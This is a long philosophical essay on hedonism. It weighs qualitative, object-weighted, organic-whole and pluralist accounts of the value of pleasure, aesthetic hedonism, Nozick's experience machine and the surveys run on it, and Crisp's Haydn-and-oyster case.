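Suppose the woman with a free hour is right that an hour of music at intensity 4 is better than an hour in the bath at intensity 6. The music then has more value than the amount of pleasure in it can explain. The extra value could come from the kind of pleasure she feels, from the thing she enjoys, from the combination of pleasure and contemplation, or from some other good in the experience. A hedonist who rejects all of these has to explain why people make the judgment if it is false.

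### A higher kind of pleasure

Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as in quantity (their intensity and duration). His test for comparing two pleasures was to ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. When they prefer it even though they know it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, Mill thought its quality was so much higher that quantity hardly mattered.

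A woman who chooses music for an hour meets the easier condition. Whether she meets the harder one depends on what she would be giving up. She might refuse to give up music for good for any number of baths, yet gladly miss one concert for a winter of them. *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value* (Fletcher, 2008) discusses a passage in which Mill leaves questions of quantity to the same judges, asking who else could say which of two pains is sharper. So a preference for music could mean that its pleasure is better or that there is more of it. The preference is evidence of higher quality only if the judges agree that the music is less pleasant, which is why the example fixes the intensities at 4 and 6.

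The British philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that if "higher" does not mean "more", it must refer to something outside pleasure, and that anyone who appeals to it has "thrown over Hedonism altogether". Moore agreed, and compared pleasure to colour. If colour were the only thing worth having, we would have no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were more of a colour. Moore thought that by "a pleasure" Mill meant the pleasure together with whatever produces it. On this reading, when Mill called sensual indulgence a lower pleasure, he was judging the excitement of the senses, and so admitting that something besides pleasure can be good or bad.

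*The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism* (Fletcher 2008) gives the best answer to this charge by separating what has value from what determines how much value it has. If one person reads Plato and another skims stones, each for 20 units of time with pleasure of intensity 10, each has 20 × 10 = 200 units of pleasure. If a hedonist multiplies the reader's pleasure by 1.5 for quality, it is worth 300 and the other person's is worth 200. This does not make reading Plato good in itself, because a bored reader gets 0 × 1.5 = 0. All the value still belongs to pleasures, just as the price of a diamond is the price of the stone even though it depends partly on colour.

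Fletcher's argument shows that Mill's view is consistent, but Fletcher admits that it is hard to see why anyone should believe it. It is obvious why a longer or more intense pleasure is better, but not why the pleasure of poetry is better than an equal pleasure from skittles. The pleasures that Mill called higher don't seem to feel superior. We also can't justify the multiplier by the ranking it gives, since we chose it to give that ranking. Van der Deijl (2018) argues in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* that any detailed account of quality will have to draw on values other than pleasure. For example, someone who says that a life of crude pleasures is low in quality because it lacks human warmth is relying on the value of warmth.

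A multiplier also doesn't solve the problem of the oyster-like creature that feels a faint pleasure for a very long time. At intensity 1, the creature needs about 107 years to match the 934,400 units in a human life. If human pleasures count ten times as much, it needs about 1,067 years. To stop it from ever catching up, a hedonist could say that each further stretch of the same pleasure is worth less than the one before. If the first million hours are worth 1,000,000, the next million half as much, and so on, the total never reaches 2,000,000. But van der Deijl objects that someone who values only pleasure has no reason for this discount, because the later hours are as pleasant as the earlier ones. The natural reason for the discount is that nothing new ever happens to the creature, but a person who gives that reason values novelty as well as pleasure.

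A hedonist could avoid multipliers by measuring enjoyment differently. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, imagines a woman who has drunk an ice-cold lemonade on a hot day and has also just read *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. The drink may have been the more intense pleasure, but she says that she would never enjoy it as much as the novel, however long it lasted. She enjoyed the novel's wit, syntax and characterization. On Crisp's account, the qualities of an experience help to determine how much she enjoys it, so the novel is better because it gives more enjoyment, which is consistent with the proportion claim. In reply to a later version of this argument, van der Deijl points out that feelings occur at particular times. If every minute of lemonade is as pleasant as the last, the enjoyment ought to add up and eventually exceed any finite amount from a novel.

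### Pleasure multiplied by the worth of its object

Feldman, who takes pleasure to be an attitude towards something, puts the difference in its object. He suggests that some objects deserve to be enjoyed more than others. A pleasure is worth more when its object is good or beautiful, and less when its object is evil or ugly. If the quartet has a worth of 2 and warm water a worth of 1, the sums come out as the critic of hedonism wants:

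hour of music = 4 × 2 = 8

hour in the bath = 6 × 1 = 6

A hedonist can adjust for truth in the same way. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, sets out a rule for well-being that he draws from Feldman. If someone takes pleasure in something that is true, the pleasure counts at its full intensity. Otherwise, we multiply its intensity by a fraction well below 1. Suppose a tennis fan feels pleasure of intensity 10 at shaking Roger Federer's hand, but the man is a lookalike. With a multiplier of 0.2, the pleasure adds only 2 to the fan's well-being. The rule does not imply that he enjoyed the handshake less than he thought.

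The result depends on exactly what someone is enjoying. Berkovski describes a cheesecake cleverly made of chicken. A diner who enjoys the taste is not mistaken, so her pleasure counts in full, but if she enjoys the thought that she is eating cheesecake, her pleasure is discounted. Similarly, a visitor admiring a forged Vermeer might be enjoying its blues and yellows, or the thought that Vermeer painted them. Feldman offers adjustments of this kind as options for hedonists, though he prefers some to others.

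Berkovski objects that the multiplier brings in a second source of value. If real or noble objects make a pleasure count for more while its amount stays the same, the extra value cannot come from added pleasure. A person's well-being then depends partly on facts outside their mind, whereas the hedonist's original idea was that only how things affect them psychologically matters. Feldman can resist this by treating the object as part of the pleasure, so that the fan who met Federer and the fan who met the lookalike had different pleasures even if they felt exactly alike. Berkovski compares this to redefining "desk" to mean a desk together with the phone on top of it. We can define words as we like, but a new definition gives us no reason to think that the phone was part of the desk all along.

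Berkovski also argues that hedonism adjusted in this way is indistinguishable from its opposite. He finds much the same formula in Aristotle, who rejected hedonism. The formula multiplies the intensity of the pleasure by the goodness of the activity, which is above 1 for good activities, between 0 and 1 for trifling ones, and below 0 for bad ones. If Feldman and Aristotle use the same formula, they disagree only about whether to call it hedonism.

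This seems to go too far, because the two sides can still disagree about a bored listener. If she gets no pleasure from the quartet, Feldman's formula gives 0 × 2 = 0, whereas someone who thinks attention to beauty is good in itself will give her hour some value. Berkovski does not face this difficulty with Aristotle, who thought that a virtuous person necessarily enjoys acting virtuously. But many people attend carefully to good music without enjoying it. Adjusted hedonism is therefore a distinct view, although the main objection to it stands. When the woman does enjoy the quartet, its worth puts it ahead of the bath, and the amount of pleasure she gets cannot explain that worth.

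Feldman's adjustment raises another problem for hedonists who were drawn to the theory because they think only what affects our experience can benefit us. As van der Deijl notes, people can be wrong about whether the thing they enjoy is worthy. Two listeners might have identical experiences, one of a fine quartet and the other of a clever but worthless imitation. On Feldman's view, the first would be better off but could never tell.

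### A whole worth more than its parts

Moore answered that enjoying beauty is an organic whole, in which the pleasure alone might be worth 1, the contemplation alone 0, and the two together 10. Sidgwick in effect subtracts the value of the contemplation from that of the whole, 10 − 0 = 10, and attributes all the value to the pleasure. By the same method, the contemplation must account for 10 − 1 = 9, even though it is worth 0 by itself, and the two parts together would account for 19 units of value in a whole worth 10. Similarly, a left shoe alone may be useless, but it doesn't follow that the right shoe accounts for the whole value of the pair.

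On Moore's view, each part keeps the value it has alone, and the remaining 9 units belong to the combination. Fletcher points out that Moore could have used the same idea to make Mill's view consistent. A pleasure worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty, worth 0 on its own, might form a whole worth 10, while the same pleasure and the use of a lower faculty might form a whole worth only 5. Fletcher does not suggest that Mill had this in mind.

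A rival idea is that the parts themselves change in value when they come together. Moore could not accept this because he used "intrinsic" in the strict sense, which requires a thing to have the same intrinsic value everywhere. Fletcher argues that Moore introduced this requirement and then read it into other people's theories. The looser sense allows for cases like Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be worth having for its own sake, though only because of its history. Jonathan Dancy uses the term "intensifiers" for features that raise the value of something else without having any value themselves. If beauty is an intensifier, a pleasure worth 1 by itself could be worth 10 when the woman takes it in music.

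| View | The pleasure by itself | The pleasure within the whole | The contemplation within the whole | The combination as such | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Moore | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Value changes with setting | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who accepts the last row can agree with Sidgwick that all the value of the enjoyed music lies in the pleasure. But Sidgwick must also hold that an equal pleasure from a bath is worth just as much, and on their view it may not be.

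Moore and his rivals can rank every experience in the same order and disagree only about where the value is. That disagreement decides whether the necessity claim is true. The claim is true if the pleasure itself is worth 10 units, because then only pleasures have value, but false if 9 of those units belong to a whole that consists partly of contemplation. The necessity claim is therefore less important than it first appears, since someone can keep it while accepting that beauty determines nine-tenths of an experience's value.

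Crisp has an objection to organic wholes. He allows that enjoyed appreciation of beauty belongs on a list of things that are good for people, but insists that only the enjoyment makes it good for them. If appreciation can add value alongside enjoyment, he asks, why can it not add value on its own? Moore could reply that some things contribute only in combination, as a left shoe does. Crisp is also in a poor position to press the point, because he uses an organic whole in the same paper. He defines a pleasure there as an experience that the person wants for how it feels, and defends its intrinsic value by saying that the value belongs to the combination of the experience and the wanting. (According to van der Deijl, Crisp no longer holds that pleasure depends on such an attitude.)

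A better objection is that organic wholes make hedonism too easy to criticize. If 9 units of value can appear when pleasure is combined with beauty, someone else can say that 9 appear when it is combined with stamp collecting, and Moore has no general rule for telling which combinations have this extra value. He thought that we have to judge each whole directly. His principle therefore shows that the music could be better than the bath without giving more pleasure, but our only reason to think that it is better is the judgment we started with.

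### Several goods within experience

A simpler proposal is that experiences contain goods besides pleasure. Van der Deijl defends it as a view about well-being. He agrees with many hedonists that only what affects our experience can make our lives go better or worse, but denies that pleasure is all that matters in experience. His list of other goods includes novelty, self-understanding, compassion and aesthetic value, though he does not claim the list is complete. On this view, the music can be better for the woman than the bath, even if it gives her less pleasure, because it gives her more of another good.

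Van der Deijl first has to stop hedonists from counting everything good in experience as pleasure. Some attitudinal accounts come close to this, because they define a pleasure as any experience that someone wants for its own sake while having it. He tests this definition with an example from the philosopher Aaron Smuts. In Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, a husband tells his wife that he has fallen in love with another woman, and the wife begs to see the woman's photograph. Smuts wanted the experience of watching this scene while he was having it, but found nothing pleasurable in it. Someone who watches Bergman instead of a cheerful comedy would naturally say that she gave up some pleasure to see something beautiful and moving. But if whatever she values in an experience counts as pleasure, she has only exchanged one pleasure for another. Van der Deijl concludes that pleasure consists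 in liking how an experience feels, and that we can value an experience for other reasons.

His evidence for the other goods comes partly from people who seem to have enough pleasure but still lack something. Some people with Alzheimer's disease are constantly joyful. Lonely people are not always miserable, but he thinks they miss something valuable if they never experience the compassion of others. The Alzheimer's example is weaker than it looks because people with dementia have also lost abilities and relationships. Someone who thinks these matter apart from experience will say that losing them is why the illness is so bad, so it is hard to tell whether the missing good is one within experience.

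This pluralism and a more flexible hedonism explain the value of novelty differently. Bramble, a hedonist about well-being, holds that a pleasure adds to a life only if it brings something new in the way of pleasure. This solves the problem of the oyster-like creature, whose million hours add hardly anything after the start. Bramble compares pleasure to colourfulness. A miniature copy of a bright Jackson Pollock painting is more colourful than a huge Mark Rothko canvas in one or two drab colours, although it has less paint. Van der Deijl rejects the comparison, arguing that a meal of many small dishes that taste merely fine is not more pleasurable than a plate of your favourite food. It might be the better meal, but then variety is good for some reason other than pleasure.

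The usual objection to such lists is that the items are not always good. Someone who does not enjoy a new experience at all may get no benefit from its novelty. Van der Deijl responds that, up to a certain level, only the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well a person's life is going. Above that level, the other goods add value, but only in experiences that contain some pleasure, and they add more the better the life is. A contented oyster's life can be worth living, but it can never rise above that level. He does not say exactly where the level is.

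This structure fits the thought that someone in agony needs relief more than poetry, but it has two awkward results. First, if the woman's life is going badly enough, the music's beauty adds nothing and she should take the bath. Yet people often turn to music when they are unhappy, and many would say it matters most to them then. Second, if Smuts's experience of the scene in *Scenes from a Marriage* was not pleasurable in any way, its beauty added nothing to his well-being, although the example was supposed to show that we can reasonably prefer such an experience to a more pleasant one. Van der Deijl could say that an evening with the film contains some pleasure even if that scene does not. Otherwise he has to drop the pleasure requirement and then face the objection about unenjoyed novelty again.

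A list is also less simple than hedonism. Van der Deijl answers that a simple theory is no better if it gets well-being wrong, which is fair. But he leaves open why these things are good and how much of one makes up for a lack of another, so his account is no more help than Moore's to someone choosing between a new experience and a beautiful one.

### Explaining the judgment away

The remaining possibility is that the music is not better than the bath and that we can explain why people think it is. Crisp suggests such an explanation for several things people value apart from pleasure. He applies it mainly to a list by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, which includes accomplishing things and being in contact with reality, but he also thinks we see creativity and aesthetic appreciation as valuable in themselves.

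The explanation starts from the fact that people usually enjoy these things and their consequences. People who aim directly at pleasure also tend to get less of it (the paradox of hedonism), which gives them a reason to adopt other aims. Crisp compares this with utilitarian ethics. A utilitarian may treat "do not lie" as a firm rule because following it usually produces good results, without thinking that honesty is good in itself. Someone might likewise make it a rule to spend time on art and friendship because this tends to make her happy. After years of this, she may come to feel that art is worth having whether or not she enjoys it, much as a miser comes to love money apart from what it buys. Her attitude is useful, but it misleads her when a philosopher asks about an unusual case in which the bath gives more pleasure and has no worse effects.

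Crisp adds that, during human evolution, hunter-gatherer groups probably rewarded successful members with status and a larger share of goods, so we may value achievement because other people esteem it. He admits that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks its value depends less on what others think, since all human beings have always sought it.

Van der Deijl answers this kind of argument, though he directs his answer at other hedonists, including Moen. The other goods usually bring pleasure, but that does not settle what to say when they don't. In those cases a hedonist must hold that a sufficiently pleasant experience without beauty, compassion or novelty is better than any rich one. If that still seems wrong after careful thought, explaining why the goods usually go together does not remove the problem.

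This answer is incomplete, because Crisp argues that habit may have shaped even our careful judgments. But explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. People may have learned to value art because it pleased them and still be right about its value. To debunk their judgment, Crisp needs to show that people would make it even if it were false, and that this is not equally true of their judgment that pleasure is good. The fact that everyone seeks pleasure is weak evidence for this difference, because it concerns what motivates people, and Sidgwick, Moore and Crisp all agree that other things motivate them too. The appeal to status is stronger against accomplishment than against beauty, since someone who listens to a quartet alone and tells nobody may still think the hour was better than an hour in the bath.

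Crisp also describes a person who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has every virtue, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life has any value for her. Like the case of Heathwood's man who is unimpressed by his friends and paintings, her case may show that a good life needs some enjoyment, but not that more enjoyment always makes it better.

Hedonists can always accept the uncomfortable conclusion, and Crisp does so in one case. He imagines someone whose desires have been changed so that she will want an oyster's pleasures more strongly than she now wants anything. Since he measures enjoyment partly by strength of desire, he concludes that the oyster's life would then be better for her than the composer Joseph Haydn's. He thinks we resist this partly because we judge from our own present preference for Haydn's life. He may well be right, and that should make us less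 confident in our judgments about such strange cases. But it gives us less reason to doubt our judgment about the music and the bath, since the woman in that example knows both and doesn't have to imagine having different desires.

### Is the aesthetic value of a work its power to please?

Philosophers of art have a similar dispute about what makes a painting or a song aesthetically good. Aesthetic hedonism is the view that a thing's aesthetic value is its power to please us in a certain way. It has been the dominant view, as van der Berg writes in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, partly because it easily explains why aesthetic value matters. On this view, we have reason to look at a good painting because we have reason to seek pleasure.

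Much good art is painful, however. Picasso's *Guernica*, for example, is shocking and full of despair. Many hedonists have responded by widening their idea of pleasure to include any experience that we value for its own sake. Critics then ask why we value the experience. If we value it because it is pleasant, the hedonist still has to explain the value of *Guernica*. If we value it for any other reason, the hedonist has explained the painting's value by something other than pleasure. Mill's defenders face the same dilemma over "quality", and attitudinal hedonists face it over the woman's preference for music.

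Another objection Van der Berg reviews is that if a painting is good because of the experience it gives, a drug or a virtual-reality headset that gave the same experience would seem just as good. Most hedonists reply that the valuable experience is an experience of that painting, so nothing else could provide it. But then they need to say why it matters that the experience is of that painting. The philosopher James Shelley thinks they can do so only by appealing to the painting's value, which is what they were trying to explain.

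A related objection is that works differ in value in more ways than our pleasures do. *Middlemarch* is a better novel than *The Da Vinci Code* because its structure is more complex, its characters have more depth and we learn more about society from it. It is hard to find a matching difference in the reader's pleasure for each of these. Shelley says that when a dance is graceful, the grace belongs to the dance and not to our experience of watching it.

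People can also enjoy bad art. Hedonists want to say that someone who loves a mediocre song overrates it, so they usually count only the pleasure of people who understand the work correctly. But if pleasure is our reason to listen, it is not clear why we should want to correct a misunderstanding that makes a song more enjoyable. Many hedonists take their standard from ideal critics, whose taste would get the most pleasure from art overall. But if everyone tried to develop that taste, they might lose the personal attachments to particular works that make art important to them. Another objection is that pleasure can't be what guides a drummer's playing if she gets pleasure from playing well only while she attends to the beat.

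Van der Berg argues that, given these objections, hedonism does not deserve its position as the default view. He does not claim that they refute hedonism, and none of them is clearly decisive.

In *Let's be Liberal*, Peacocke (2020) keeps the idea that a work's aesthetic value comes from the value of experiencing it, but does not limit that value to pleasure. On her view, which she calls liberalism, anything valuable about a correct and complete experience of a work's sensory features can count, as long as the value is distinctive of the experience. By "distinctive" she means that we could not get it, or nearly as much of it, from something like a description. The experience might be humbling, instructive or thrilling.

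One of Peacocke's examples is the Spring Temple Buddha, a 420-foot statue in Henan, China. People who stand in front of it are likely to feel tiny. This may be uncomfortable or dizzying, but it can also humble or comfort them and make them think about their place in the universe. Reading the statue's height does not have this effect. Another example is Anselm Kiefer's *Seraphim*, a partly burnt painting made with thick paint and straw. It shows a snake at the foot of a ladder under a dismal sky, and is about the Nazi idea of salvation by fire. Peacocke thinks that someone who responds to it properly will feel dismay and perhaps disgust, but no pleasure, and will understand something about that horror that no description could convey. An aesthetic hedonist would have to say that *Seraphim* has no aesthetic value.

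The hedonist could reply that the painting has artistic or moral value rather than aesthetic value, or that viewers do get some pleasure from it. The second reply is hard to rule out, since people go to museums to see Kiefer's work and praise it. Peacocke's statue is perhaps the safer example, because her argument allows that viewers feel pleasure. It requires only that the feeling of smallness have some value other than that of pleasure.

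Shelley's complaint about the graceful dance applies to liberalism as well as to aesthetic hedonism, because it applies to any view that derives the value of a work from the value of experiencing it. In one version of his argument about drugs, Shelley objects that, on such a view, a drug that gave us the experience of a great portrait would have to be as aesthetically valuable as the portrait. Peacocke replies that the experience would not be of the drug's own colours and shapes, so it would not make the drug beautiful. Her reply leaves open whether someone who could take the drug would still have a reason to visit the museum.

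Someone can be a hedonist about art without being a hedonist about value in general. She might think that a painting's aesthetic value is only its power to please, and also think that knowledge, justice and friendship are good in themselves. She could even say, as Mill might, that the pleasure of looking at a painting is better than an equal pleasure from a bath.

The reverse combination is also possible, but it depends on the kind of hedonism. A hedonist about well-being can hold that beauty has a value of its own and makes the world better, as long as she also holds that it benefits people only through their enjoyment. Crisp recommends that hedonists about well-being accept aesthetic values of this sort, because these values help to explain what people enjoy in a novel. A hedonist about value can agree with Peacocke that *Seraphim* is a great painting for reasons other than pleasure, in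 the way that a chess move can be brilliant whether or not anyone enjoys it. But she has to treat greatness as success by the standards of painting, which does not by itself make the world better. If the painting burned and nobody ever lost any pleasure as a result, she would have to say that nothing of intrinsic value had been lost.

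## What is given up for more pleasure

The woman who chooses between an hour of music and an hour in the bath risks very little, because she keeps the rest of her life either way. Critics of hedonism have imagined much larger exchanges, in which someone gives up nearly everything except pleasure and gets slightly more pleasure in return. Their argument concerns what is good for the person who makes the exchange:

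1. If pleasure is the only thing good for a person, giving up everything else for slightly more pleasure is no loss to them.
2. Some exchanges of this kind are a loss.
3. So something other than pleasure is good for people.

Suppose a woman's life will contain friends, work she is proud of, some understanding of the world, and 400 units of pleasure after subtracting pains. She could instead have 401 units and none of the other things. The 400 already includes all the enjoyment her friends and work give her, so a hedonist who measures value by net pleasure has to recommend the exchange.

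A hedonist like Feldman, who gives more weight to pleasure taken in worthy or real objects, can reject the first premise. Most other hedonists accept it and deny the second. The critic does not have to say that pleasure matters little, because a refusal of 401 units is enough for the argument, even from someone who would accept 4,000.

### A life without thought and a life with a child's mind

Moore borrowed the oyster from Plato's *Philebus*, where it is part of a longer test of whether pleasure or thought is the good. Socrates and Protarchus agree that the good must be sufficient, meaning that whoever has it needs nothing more. They then compare a life of the greatest pleasures without any thought with a life of thought without pleasure or pain. Protarchus finds neither desirable and says that everyone would prefer a life that combines pleasure and thought. Socrates concludes that neither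 is the good, because a life with only one of them needs something more.

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle noticed that both hedonists and their opponents can use arguments from addition. The mathematician Eudoxus, who thought pleasure was the good, had argued that adding pleasure to just conduct makes it more desirable. Aristotle answered that this shows only that pleasure is one good among others, since any good is more desirable together with another. Plato's argument likewise shows at most that pleasure is not the whole good.

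But the memory, foresight and self-awareness that Socrates takes away are large sources of pleasure. Protarchus is supposed to imagine having the greatest pleasures possible, which is hard to do while also imagining that he has no memory or foresight. Readers who reject the oyster's life may do so because they think it would be less pleasant than their own.

Aristotle's case removes much less. He thought nobody would choose to keep a child's intellect for life, even to enjoy a child's pleasures to the highest degree. A child knows when she is happy, remembers her birthday and loves her parents. She lacks only an adult's understanding and whatever depends on it. Children often seem to enjoy themselves more than adults do, so it is harder to explain this refusal by saying that the child's life has less pleasure.

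A hedonist could say that adults dread losing abilities they already have, which a child would not miss. That explanation would not apply to parents who could give a contented eight-year-old a treatment that kept her mind as it is and guaranteed her a long, carefree life. Most parents would refuse, and they would think they were doing so for her sake. Their judgment may still be wrong, since many people with intellectual disabilities live happily, and outsiders may underrate lives that differ from their own.

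Aristotle also claimed that we would care about sight, memory, knowledge and virtue even if they brought no pleasure. He allowed that pleasure might always accompany them, but thought this irrelevant if we would choose them without it. Crisp's joyless novelist casts doubt on the claim if it means that these things benefit someone who enjoys none of them. The example of the adult with a child's mind is more useful to critics of hedonism because both lives it compares are pleasant.

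### The experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a machine, built by neuropsychologists, that can give you any experience you want, but not the real events those experiences seem to be about. You float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, while it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you do not know that you are in a machine. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In Nozick's 1989 version, you enter for the rest of your life, and the experiences can include surprises.

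Unlike the oyster, someone in the machine has memory, thought, music and apparent friends. Nozick still expected most of us to refuse to plug in, and gave three reasons. We want to do things as well as experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

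Nozick then imagined machines that would meet these objections. A transformation machine would first make you brave or witty. A result machine would bring about whatever results you would have produced in the world. He thought that we would still be reluctant to use them, because it disturbs us that the machines would be living our lives for us.

Nozick's other example involves no technology. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. The critics who praise him laugh at him in private, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few people would wish this life on their child, however pleasant it felt. Nozick explained that the man takes pleasure in these things because he thinks they are real and wants them to be real.

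*Hedonism Reconsidered* improves on the experience machine example by removing the choice to enter the machine. Crisp describes a woman, P, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and loving, and enjoys all of it. Another woman, Q, has been in a machine since birth that replays P's experiences exactly. Hedonism about well-being implies that their lives are equally good for them. Crisp, who defends hedonism, admits that most people will recoil from this. Q has no earlier life to miss and never decides anything, so neither fear of tanks nor loyalty to her family can explain the reaction.

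Crisp offers hedonists several replies besides those from habit and evolution. He argues that accomplishments look less important from a wider perspective. Writing *War and Peace* is a small thing compared with creating a universe, and Einstein's physics might impress nobody if everyone were as clever as he was. This weakens the case for rare achievement but hardly affects the case for real friendship, whose value doesn't depend on rarity. Crisp also suggests that P's choices may be no freer than Q's if everything we do has prior causes. But even if neither woman has free will, P's friends are real, unlike Q's.

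Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, doubts that bias fully explains our reaction to the machine. He suggests that the machine might fail to provide the best pleasures of love. In real life, a friend who does not care about you will sooner or later misread your mood or lose patience, and you will miss some pleasure even if you never notice. Perhaps only real love can produce the right behaviour for years. This could explain, on hedonist grounds, why entering the machine would be a mistake. But this explanation doesn't apply to Q, who has exact copies of experiences that P had with people who loved her.

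Bramble argues more generally that nothing can benefit or harm us without affecting our experience. If fame could benefit an artist without affecting his experience, he says, it could do so after his death. But Van Gogh's enormous fame after he died does not make his life any less unfortunate. Likewise, contempt that the deceived man never notices cannot harm him.

This is a good argument against counting fame as a benefit in itself. It is weaker against Nozick, who values an active connection with the world, in which a person explores it, responds to it and changes it. Dead people do none of this, so Nozick can agree that Van Gogh's posthumous fame did not benefit him and still say that Q's life lacks something that P's has.

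### Putting the machine to a vote

Many philosophers assumed that people would refuse the machine, and that they would do so because they value reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, explains the refusal better. Weijers cites research suggesting that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose a woman's present life is worth 100 to her and a life in the machine would be worth 150. If she halves the value of the machine life because it is something she would gain, she compares 75 with 100 and refuses, although she would be 50 better off in the machine.

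The bias shows up in ordinary choices. In one experiment that Weijers describes, students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, and only about 10% accepted a free swap. To test for the bias in the machine case, Weijers reverses the starting point, so that you learn at a conference that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine. You visit reality, which is duller, and find that most of your friends and relatives are in machines or never existed. You can stay in reality or return to the machine and forget the visit. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this version than in Nozick's.

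The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case by telling 72 American students, in three groups of 24, that they were living in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. One group heard nothing about their real lives, one heard that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and one heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers later tested Nozick's original offer on another group of students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013).

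| Version | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to enter the machine | 79 | 84% |
| Already inside, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| Already inside, really a rich artist in Monaco | 24 | 50% |

If people cared only about keeping what they had, about 84% of those already in the machine should have stayed. In the group that heard nothing about their real lives, only 46% did. That group had 24 people, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the two figures come from different samples, but the gap is large. Many of these students had some other reason to choose reality, even if it was partly curiosity.

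We learn little from the prison version, because Nozick said that he was not asking whether the machine is better than a terrible life. The Monaco version is more interesting because the life on offer was real and sounded very pleasant. Someone who cared only about pleasure would probably have taken it, and so would someone who cared only about reality. Yet half the students chose to stay where they were, perhaps because they did not want to lose the people they knew.

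Basil Smith, a critic of these experiments, thinks relationships may explain the result and that wanting to keep them may be rational. In a version that put more stress on the familiar life, 59% of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine, as did 71% in Smith's similar test on a more varied group in two countries. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, followed this up with surveys that varied which relationships people could keep. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring existing things of value is sometimes fully rational. For example, a father who would not exchange his daughter for a slightly more delightful child is not making a mistake about gains and losses.

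Rowland objects that De Brigard's cases remove the bias against the machine only by introducing a bias in its favour. Weijers tried to avoid both biases by asking about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and must now settle in one of them. In a 2011 survey, 60% of 124 students thought Boris should choose the machine, compared with 48% of 93 in a version without this even split. The difference is about what status quo bias would predict, but it is only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

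Those students had read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, so Boris would keep one of the things Nozick thought the machine lacked. Weijers later changed the wording to say that people only felt as if they made such decisions. He concluded that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters to well-being. That is a fair reading of a divided vote, though hedonism still implies that everyone who chose reality for Boris was wrong about what was good for him.

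Later experiments changed the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of their participants would enter the usual machine, while 53% would take a pill that provided the same experiences. The increase suggests that tanks and electrodes put many people off. But 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities, which is some evidence that people also want to be able to do things. Kelly Inglis asked about a future in which everyone is attached to a machine that provides pure pleasure without a simulated world, and only 5.3% thought it a good one. Her question is closer to hedonism about value than the others because it concerns a whole world rather than one person's choice.

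*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still attributes much of the refusal to status quo bias and risk aversion. It also cites users who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these users mostly deal with other real people, so their example shows that a simulated setting can be good, but not that simulated friends are.

### Choosing what will not make you happier

People may knowingly give up happiness in more ordinary choices too. Imagine a survey in which people say which of two jobs would make them happier and which they would choose. One job pays well but leaves little time for sleep, and the other pays less but lets people rest. Some might choose the tiring job even though they expect to be happier in the other, perhaps because they want its status or the extra money for their families.

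Such answers would count against the claim that people always choose what they expect to be most pleasant, but they would be much weaker evidence about what is good. Someone who gives up happiness for her family may be choosing more pleasure overall but less for herself, and a hedonist about value can approve of that. Someone who takes the tiring job for its status may be making a mistake. The survey would also rely on people to predict their own happiness, which they may do badly.

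A refusal to enter the machine is open to the same doubts. It shows that a person prefers reality, at least when she imagines the choice. To conclude that reality is good for her, we need a further premise, such as that whatever people want on reflection is good for them. Nozick did not want to rely on that premise, because it would make getting what we desire the basic good. He thought that we want a connection to reality because it is valuable, and that we would be right to want it even if we did not.

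He thinks refusing to plug in is evidence about value only if it expresses a judgment that life in the machine is worse. A person might refuse because she is frightened or has promised to look after her brother. Or she might judge that reality would be better for her and plug in anyway because she is exhausted. Surveys would be more useful if they described P and Q and asked whose life was better. The answers could still be biased, but they would not reflect a mere preference for one's own life.

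### Haydn and the oyster

In Crisp's other case, you can give up everything in a good life for a much longer life. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as you like.

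Suppose that Haydn's pleasure has an average intensity of 5 and the oyster's an intensity of 0.01. Measuring duration in years, the totals are:

Haydn: 5 × 77 = 385

Oyster: 0.01 × 38,500 = 385

The totals are equal after 38,500 years, and after that the oyster's is larger. Making its pleasure ten times fainter only delays this point to 385,000 years. Hardly anyone believes that the oyster's life ever becomes the better one.

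The hedonist's sum could be wrong because it counts only pleasure, or because it lets even tiny amounts of a good add up without limit. Counting more goods does not fix the second problem. Suppose friendship, knowledge and musical achievement together add 10 units for each year of Haydn's life. His total rises to 385 + 770 = 1,155, but the oyster's total still passes his after 115,500 years. A theory that counted only knowledge would have the same problem with an immortal who learned the number of bricks in one more wall each year.

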